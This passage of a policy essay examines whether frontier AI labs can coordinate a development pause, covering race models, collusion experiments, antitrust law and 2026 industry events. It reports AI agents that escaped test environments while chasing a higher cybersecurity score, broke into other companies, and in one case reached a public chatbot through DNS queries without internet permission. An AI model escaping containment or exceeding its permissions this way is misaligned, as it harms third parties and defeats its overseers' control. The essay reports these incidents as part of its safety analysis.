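Small numbers help in this version, since two rivals can keep an agreement despite a much greater temptation to break it than ten could. But the result now depends on what the labs believe about the race, and the agreement may collapse if even one lab thinks a decisive lead is within reach. Labs have less reason to break it if they believe the winner might lose control of its own system, because winning is then worth less.

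The biologists of 1974 faced nothing like this, since a scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained only a temporary lead.

### Experiments with small markets

Economists have tested whether people behave as these models predict by paying them to run imaginary firms. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same conditions. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. All the firms would earn more if all produced less, so output is a direct measure of restraint.

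Huck and colleagues found some collusion when there were two firms. Groups of three tended to produce what theory predicts for firms that each pursue their own interest. Groups of four or five never colluded and usually produced at least as much as the theory predicts, with a few coming close to the output of a fully competitive market.

More time may help players learn to trust one another, but its effect seems to depend on how many players there are. In an earlier experiment, competition in the first 25 to 50 periods slowly gave way to collusion over 1,200 periods. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated it and got the same result with two firms. With four, no group colluded permanently, and average output stayed above the self-interested level throughout.

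Two companies lead the AI field, but five to eight are close enough to matter. These experiments suggest that even five rivals are too many for restraint to hold easily, which is discouraging for anyone counting on the industry's small size.

However, the experiments leave out some things that might help the AI labs. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews this literature, and several of the group-size effects it reports come from experiments in which players could not communicate. In one such study, output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. The heads of AI labs can talk, make public promises and hire inspectors, if the law allows it. They may also fear a disaster, whereas a player in an experiment loses only a little money when cooperation fails. On the other hand, the players could always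 recover in the next round, and the labs might not be able to.

### A race with two runners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the case the price-competition result leaves out, a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its skill minus its level of safety. The team with the most progress wins, and the lower the winner's level of safety, the greater the chance of disaster.

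The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how they feel about losing. "Enmity" measures this on a scale from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins as long as the result is safe, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The mechanism is clearest when every team knows the others' skill. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful the runner-up can overtake it by taking a little less care. The runner-up will do this unless the extra danger outweighs its dislike of losing. The leader can therefore afford this much safety, up to a maximum of 1:

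leader's safety = gap in skill between the top two teams ÷ enmity

More teams usually means a smaller gap between the top two, and so less safety. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three, 83 percent with five and 91 percent with ten. A team with no rivals would take full care and run no risk.

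These percentages come from deliberately harsh assumptions and don't measure the real danger from AI. They are more useful for showing how risk changes with the number of teams. Most of the risk arrives with the second team, and going from ten teams to five removes only a little of it. In this model, reducing enmity can lower risk more than reducing the number of teams. With two teams and enmity of one half, the leader can take twice as much care as under full enmity for the same gap, until care reaches its maximum.

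Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race can become more dangerous as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind also knows it could take the lead by sacrificing a little safety. In Stigler's account, by contrast, visibility discourages cheating, because firms already have an agreement and watch for violations of it. Armstrong's teams have no agreement and see only one another's capabilities. Labs that published their exact capabilities without any way to verify one another's restraint could therefore increase the temptation to cut safety without making cheating easier to detect.

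### The most optimistic member decides

A group can fail to hold back even when nobody in it is selfish. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). In their scenario, several people who want only what is best for everyone can each take an action that would affect everyone, and each has to estimate whether it would do more good than harm. It takes only one of them to act, so the decision falls to whoever has the most favorable estimate, who is also the person most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

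Suppose an experiment is too dangerous to run, and each laboratory has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 19 percent with two laboratories, 41 percent with five and 69 percent with eleven.

Having few rivals helps here too, as does communication among them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their information or defer to what the group would decide, even when they privately disagree. Berg did something similar when he suspended the SV40 experiment in 1971.

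An AI lab has less reason to defer. Each lab may sincerely believe that it is more careful than its rivals and that the world is safer if it stays ahead. Felstead thinks this belief is part of why they all continue. The curse also works in reverse when every member can block a decision to resume work. The most pessimistic member then decides, and a pause can last much longer than most of the group thinks sensible.

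### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI designed a scheme that tries to deal with several of these problems at once. Instead of a general halt, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that a specific discovery should trigger a specific pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping someone to build a biological weapon.
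2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it and withdraws it from use if it has already been released. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and holds back related research from publication.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, and adds safeguards. A third party should probably oversee this.
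5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett published in 2023 has some of what made the Berg letter easy to accept. It lets most work continue, and it tells developers what they must do to resume the work they have paused. Experts favored the basic idea at the time. In a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

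But Alaga and Schuett treat as open questions how dangerous a capability must be to count as "sufficiently" dangerous, and how alike two models must be to count as similar. Such vague thresholds could undermine cooperation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which people contribute to a common effort to avoid a climate catastrophe. When participants were unsure where the danger point was or what would happen beyond it, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Each expected the others to contribute less. Mengesha proposes that labs, cloud companies and government agencies file plans with a public authority for how they would respond to given scenarios, so that they could at least form accurate expectations of one another.

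The scheme also bars developers from releasing the weights of frontier models, since they could not recall the copies. A developer that has fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up. Alaga and Schuett raise this possibility for a version of the scheme with several auditors, whose different tests would give that developer more ways to trigger a pause.

They describe four ways to run the scheme. Felstead's analysis suggests how much trouble each might cause under American antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors:

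| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor with a separate contract with each developer | The auditor | Intermediate |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Very low |

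Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor among the versions that need no new law. The auditor would apply the same tests to every company and could see inside each one. This also comes closest of the options listed to solving Stigler's problem, because rivals would not have to infer cheating from the outside. But companies might lose billions of dollars on one auditor's judgment, and they would accept that risk only if their main competitors did too.

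### A safety pause can look like a cartel

The biologists of 1974 were mostly academics with no product to withhold, and antitrust law was no obstacle to their pause, but it may be a serious obstacle for AI companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are one such kind, and Felstead points out that a coordinated pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

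Commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties would help a pause work by reassuring rivals, but they also make the legal problem worse because they are evidence that the companies made an agreement. A lab can pause on its own without breaking the law, but doing so achieves little.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and suits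 by state attorneys general, whom federal officials cannot restrain.

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, days after the companies' leaders had publicly agreed that development should slow. The plaintiffs argue that this was an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Public statements of a shared opinion are far from a contract with inspectors, and the suit may well fail, but it shows that even such statements can lead to a lawsuit.

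Some lawyers think the companies exaggerate the antitrust problem. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin such work. Sharing test results or agreeing on how to report accidents is much safer legally than agreeing to pause, which remains the hard case.

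### Exemptions, guidance and a defense

Dario Amodei asked in September 2026 for a narrow government waiver covering certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an exemption, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

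A few firms can coordinate more easily than many. This gives people hope for an AI pause, but it is also why antitrust officials worry about cartels in concentrated industries. Suspicion of a pause agreed among the leading labs therefore has a sound basis in theory, since they would profit if it also held back their challengers.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the enforcement agencies would help. One cited industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and did not ask for public comments on new ones until February 2026. Companies can request an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

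Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for legislation because guidance would not protect anyone from private plaintiffs or state law. (Its authors helped develop the proposal they recommend.) They cite cybersecurity as a precedent. Companies had been reluctant to warn competitors about attacks, and a 2014 statement from the agencies did not fully reassure them. In 2015 Congress passed a law declaring that sharing such information for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law.

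In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two members of the House, introduced a similar bill for AI, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Unlike the cybersecurity law, it would also cover coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. The risks it lists include help with making weapons of mass destruction, substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, and theft of American models by China and three other countries. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop one that was likely to increase the risks.

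The bill offers an affirmative defense, so a company that is sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to address a listed risk. A market leader could find it difficult to prove that this was its only purpose. A pause between the top two labs would be the easiest to negotiate and monitor, but it might also save each of them billions of dollars in computing costs, and they would have to convince a court that the savings played no part in their decision.

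Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to do this in the near term. Such a law would also make the number of rivals much less important, since a regulator can apply the same rule to fifty companies as to five.

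## Do the frontier labs act as a community?

The biologists of 1974 knew one another, traded enzymes and plasmids, and mostly relied on grants from the same agency. Any of them could stop a risky experiment by not doing it. People at the frontier labs know one another too, but they trade much less and answer to different investors, and hardly any of them could stop a training run.

### Former colleagues

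Several labs are offshoots of others. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and their co-founders set up OpenAI in 2015, when Google had the leading AI lab. They trusted a nonprofit more than a for-profit company to build artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023.

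Senior researchers have kept moving between these companies. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2024 and is now chief scientist of a newer company, Thinking Machines. Jan Leike worked on safety at Google DeepMind, then at OpenAI, then at Anthropic. Shengjia Zhao helped create ChatGPT before becoming chief scientist of Meta's AI lab. At least eight of the first twenty signatories listed on *Pacing the Frontier* had previously worked for another frontier lab.

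SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of technology workers, measured some of this movement in its 2025 report on tech talent. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Two years after joining, about 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. The ratios don't show how many people moved, and they predate Meta's hiring campaign in the summer of 2025. But if a third of OpenAI's recruits leave within two years, its rivals probably employ many people who know its staff.

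Researchers who know each other have not always trusted each other. Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object to his experiment, and the two stayed in the same field. But AI researchers who lost faith in their employer have several times left to start a competitor, so disputes about safety have increased the number of companies in the race. The heads of the two leading companies are still at odds. In August 2026 Altman warned against a future in which a few powerful companies dominate AI, and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* connects his remark with Amodei.

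### Joint work on safety

The labs' safety researchers behave most like an academic community. In 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and Schulman wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three others, an early attempt to turn general worries about AI into research problems. Ten years later all three signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Amodei and Olah from Anthropic and Schulman from Thinking Machines. In 2025 several dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urges developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning and spot bad intentions in it.

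In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to develop safety practices together. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The six members at that point did not include Musk's company or any Chinese developer. The members later agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Forum cannot order any of them to stop anything.

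*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. The commitment covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, and OpenAI, which still competes with Anthropic, decides which projects qualify.

Competition for staff may do more than such promises to spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a modern version of the peer pressure of 1974, with recruiters in place of grant reviewers. However, Amodei is describing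 the success of his own strategy, and these practices rarely require a company to fall behind its competitors.

### Secrets, shareholders and staff

When Berg asked Boyer for his enzyme, Boyer said "Sure". By contrast, *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models because, it said, OpenAI's engineers had broken terms that forbid customers to build competing services. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use the models for safety testing, so the two companies were trying to share what bears on safety while guarding the rest.

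The same facts often bear on both safety and competition. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, unusual access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A rival deciding whether it could slow down without falling behind would want to see this evidence. Academic biologists needed to publish to get credit for their work, while AI companies can profit from a discovery for as long as they keep it secret.

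Investors put pressure on the labs that the Asilomar biologists did not face. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a $30 trillion market. Anthropic and OpenAI could still lawfully accept a costly pause, though their corporate form does not require one. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its public purpose alongside profit, and OpenAI's business took the same form in 2025.

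The largest difference may be in what one person can do. Mertz was able to end her experiment by abandoning it, but a frontier training run has a large staff, and a colleague can replace an engineer who refuses to take part. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", OpenAI continued training models. Researchers might be able to stop a run if enough of them refused together, since their skills are scarce, but nobody has organized such a refusal on any scale.

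In practice, a few executives and their boards have the power to stop. They form an even smaller group than Berg's, but they also have the most to lose from stopping.

### What the labs did in 2026

The members of Berg's committee stopped their own experiments and, at the same time, asked the NIH to create a system for deciding how to resume. The labs made many similar requests in 2026, but only OpenAI stopped all of its work.

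| Date | Step | Did those able to do the work stop? | Who was to create the means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg letter | Yes | The NIH and an international meeting |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's call for a way to pause | No | An international effort |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | No | The U.S. government, with other countries |
| July and September 2026 | OpenAI's pauses | Yes, at one company | OpenAI |
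| September 2026 | White House Accord | No | The companies, with outside auditors |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's proposal for shared limits | No, but they might at a future limit | The labs together |
| December 2026 | Anthropic's reply | No | The labs together, using more measures |

Anthropic made its call on June 4. According to Axios, no other frontier lab had yet asked outright for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide. Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic did not offer to pause before other labs did. Berg's committee could have taken a similar approach in April 1974 by asking the Academy to design a moratorium for later use, but its members instead agreed to defer some of their own experiments.

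### The July letter

The idea spread to employees within two months. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later.

Its signatories asked the U.S. government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), though they wanted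 the option of one later.

A copy of the list made on the first day has 1,134 signatories, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter were anonymous. By August 4 the total had passed 1,300, according to Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The AI researcher Andrew Trask divided an early count by the number of employees on LinkedIn, and the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the results:

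| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These rates are rough. The employee counts include sales and administrative staff, and the signatories include a recruiter and an account executive. The Google figure divides signatures from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone, so DeepMind's real rate was even lower. Mowshowitz thinks the share was much higher among prominent people. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all signed.

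The main absentee was SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI. Four American companies supplied 98 percent of the first day's signatures, so few if any came from Chinese developers. Amodei was the only head of a leading lab among the names at the top of the list. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so it was not a revolt by staff against their employers.

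Mowshowitz defends the mild request because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it had already arrived. Berg's committee reasoned in much the same way when it left most gene splicing outside its moratorium. But its members still gave up some experiments, while signing *Pacing the Frontier* did not oblige anyone to put off a training run. Nate Soares of MIRI, the organization that published Grace's study of Asilomar, called the statement "softpedaling" for describing a possible catastrophe in gentle terms. Schulman signed, but added that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

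Nolan also quotes Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies. Johnston thinks the industry's "many bitter rivalries and disagreements" make the consensus a warning worth heeding. The consensus is good evidence that researchers at rival labs share a fear, as the biologists had to before they could act. The chief scientists who signed were in about the same position as Cohen, Boyer and Berg and could have tried to commit their companies to something, but they petitioned a government instead.

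### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI did pause training, but in response to its own security incidents. On July 20 it discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face, and it shut the agents down. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company then paused training for two weeks while it improved its security. On September 20 another agent escaped. It had no permission to use the internet, but it used a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, to send queries to a public chatbot.

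OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers intervened soon afterward. On September 25 the company announced a second pause, covering the training, evaluation and tool use of its latest models. It promised to abandon the affected training run and start a new one with stronger corrections. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other companies continued as usual. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported these details in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

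OpenAI's pause in training resembles the Berg letter more than anything else the labs did in 2026. The people able to do the work stopped it, and they set a condition for resuming it instead of a date. OpenAI would first confirm that the gap was closed and attack its own system again to look for other gaps. It also expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

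The differences are large, though. Berg's committee knew of no accident, whereas OpenAI stopped after its safeguards had failed in public, and then failed again. OpenAI's first pause lasted about a fifteenth as long as the moratorium, and other labs did not stop with it. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing, if one developer's model produced a dangerous test result, the others would pause work on similar models. Anthropic did part of this, but its main work continued. It had found three escapes among more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and 北京商报 reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze some training environments and suspended training it considered nonessential.

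OpenAI later said it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't easily judge how far the pause set the company back, but one as long as the biologists' would probably have set it back a good deal more.

### An accord at the White House

Earlier in September, Amodei (2026) had committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, whether or not its competitors did the same. The evaluators would check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators. Evaluators cannot slow a company down by themselves, but no agreement to slow down would be credible without something like them, so it was useful for one company to go first.

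The other companies moved in the same direction on September 29, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence." They made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

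The accord brought in two companies that had little or no part in the July letter. SpaceX's signature filled the most obvious gap among the American developers, and Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips. The commitments cover how a company checks its work but do not limit how fast it works. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A few days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

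Asilomar's rules gained force when the NIH attached them to its grants, but the accord depends on the companies' own word.

### Limits measured by perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the year's most specific proposal on November 22. He asked the labs to promise not to cross common limits until they understood their models' behavior better and had better tools for monitoring it. They would also agree on shared tests and check one another's safety claims (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

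Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test document, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. One looks up the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, and averages over the document:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better prediction lowers both numbers. In the figures OpenAI published, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99, while the company's latest models are below 0.8. (These must be losses, because a perplexity cannot be less than 1.)

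Pachocki acknowledged that the scores would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

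Anthropic answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve, praised Pachocki for sharing data that labs usually keep to themselves, and offered to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three faults in it as the basis for a limit. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), summarizes them:

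- Loss describes only the first stage of training, so it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward successful answers.
- A lab can shift the number by changing how it sets up training or formats the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Four OpenAI models illustrate the first fault. The index in the last column measures overall capability, and higher is better:

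| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet o1 and o3 are both more capable. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 could do far more. The labs also measure loss on their own private code, so one can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their absolute levels.

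These objections are strong against a limit based only on loss. But Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two scientists agree more than their exchange suggests. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both men had signed the July letter, but neither has committed his company to stopping at any particular number.

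### Agreement or talk?

On an optimistic reading, the labs are negotiating, slowly and in public. They began with a general wish for some way to pause, and by December two of them had published formerly secret data and were arguing over how to measure a limit. Publishing the data was a risk, because it could help a competitor. The biologists took three years to get from Pollack's telephone call to the Berg letter, and the labs have so far had six months.

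The labs also face a harder task than Berg's committee did, so their request for tools need not be an evasion. The committee could describe two types of experiment in a few lines and ask people not to do them. The labs mostly want to continue more slowly, and a limit on the pace of development is useless until people agree on how to measure it. Antitrust law gives the labs a further reason to involve the government before they promise one another anything.

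Skeptics can reply that no lab has yet given up anything for an agreement. OpenAI stopped because its own systems had failed. In his November essay, Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for legislation with speed limits. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself at all, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Industry and government have also each passed the job to the other. The labs' employees asked Washington in July for the means to slow down, and in September Washington told the companies to look after themselves.

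The skeptics have the better case so far. Researchers at the labs share a fear, a literature and many former colleagues, roughly as the biologists did in 1973, when they were writing letters of concern. The following spring, Berg's committee decided on a halt in one day, because enough of the people present ran the laboratories concerned. Pachocki and Kaplan could probably agree on a set of measures almost as quickly. But they would then have to persuade their companies to specify a limit and hold back a finished model that exceeded it, while Google, Meta and SpaceX decided whether to do the same.

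## How fast do open-weight models spread frontier capabilities?

On November 4, 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about as capable as the best one publicly available nine weeks earlier. Anyone with enough chips could then run it, including people who would not be bound by any agreement among the labs. Releases like this spread capabilities within months, but they do much less to increase the number of organizations that could train the next frontier model.

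### What a downloader can do

A company that sells access to a closed model can ban a customer, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer has no such control over someone who has downloaded its model's weights and runs them privately.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, lists several good reasons for users to want that independence in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Their data never leaves their machines, they pay only for computing, and they can adapt the model to their work. Nobody else can change or retire a model that users depend on. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

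But anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards as easily as they can add features. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a little further training often undoes this. AISI did not need to retrain V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because it rarely refused hacking tasks, and when it did, the testers only had to ask again a few times. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

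A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can delete the original file, but existing copies will still work and their owners can share them. Cohen, by contrast, knew who had his plasmid and had made each recipient promise not to share it.

### Running a model and training the next one

Kimi K3, the model on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Stored at one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least 35 chips, compared with roughly 32,000 for a frontier training run. Renting 35 would cost under $100 an hour, which is too much for most hobbyists but easily within reach of a company, a university or a well-funded criminal gang.

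Adapting a model means training it further, usually on a modest set of examples, to give it a new skill or change how it behaves. This is often cheap. But the weights alone don't provide enough information to train a successor from scratch. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe.

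A pause would need agreement only from organizations that can train the next frontier model, and very few publishers of open models can do that. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open-weight models, of which just 23 outscored every earlier open model.

Adapting an existing model is becoming harder to distinguish from training a new one, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Kimi K3's weights had been public since the summer, so another company with enough chips and skill could have attempted the same thing. A pause that covered only models trained from scratch would still allow this.

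### Reasons to give the weights away

Moonshot had a practical reason to release Kimi K3's weights, which let other companies serve the customers that it could not. Three days after unveiling the model in July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, Scientific American reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Open models also benefit the public. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. These are good arguments for open models in general but weaker ones for releasing the most capable models, since a cassava model is far from the frontier.

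Supporters also argue that openness makes AI safer. An open letter quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, compares open models to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. Moonshot similarly argues that owners of old, neglected programs could use an open model to find flaws in them. The comparison with software only partly holds, because a fix to a program protects the users who install it, but a criminal can keep using an old copy of an open model after someone strengthens its safeguards.

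The strongest evidence against releasing model weights comes from tests of what open-weight models can already do. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August, to turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to develop, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier at the time, so even models that lag the frontier can endanger people whose browsers are out of date.

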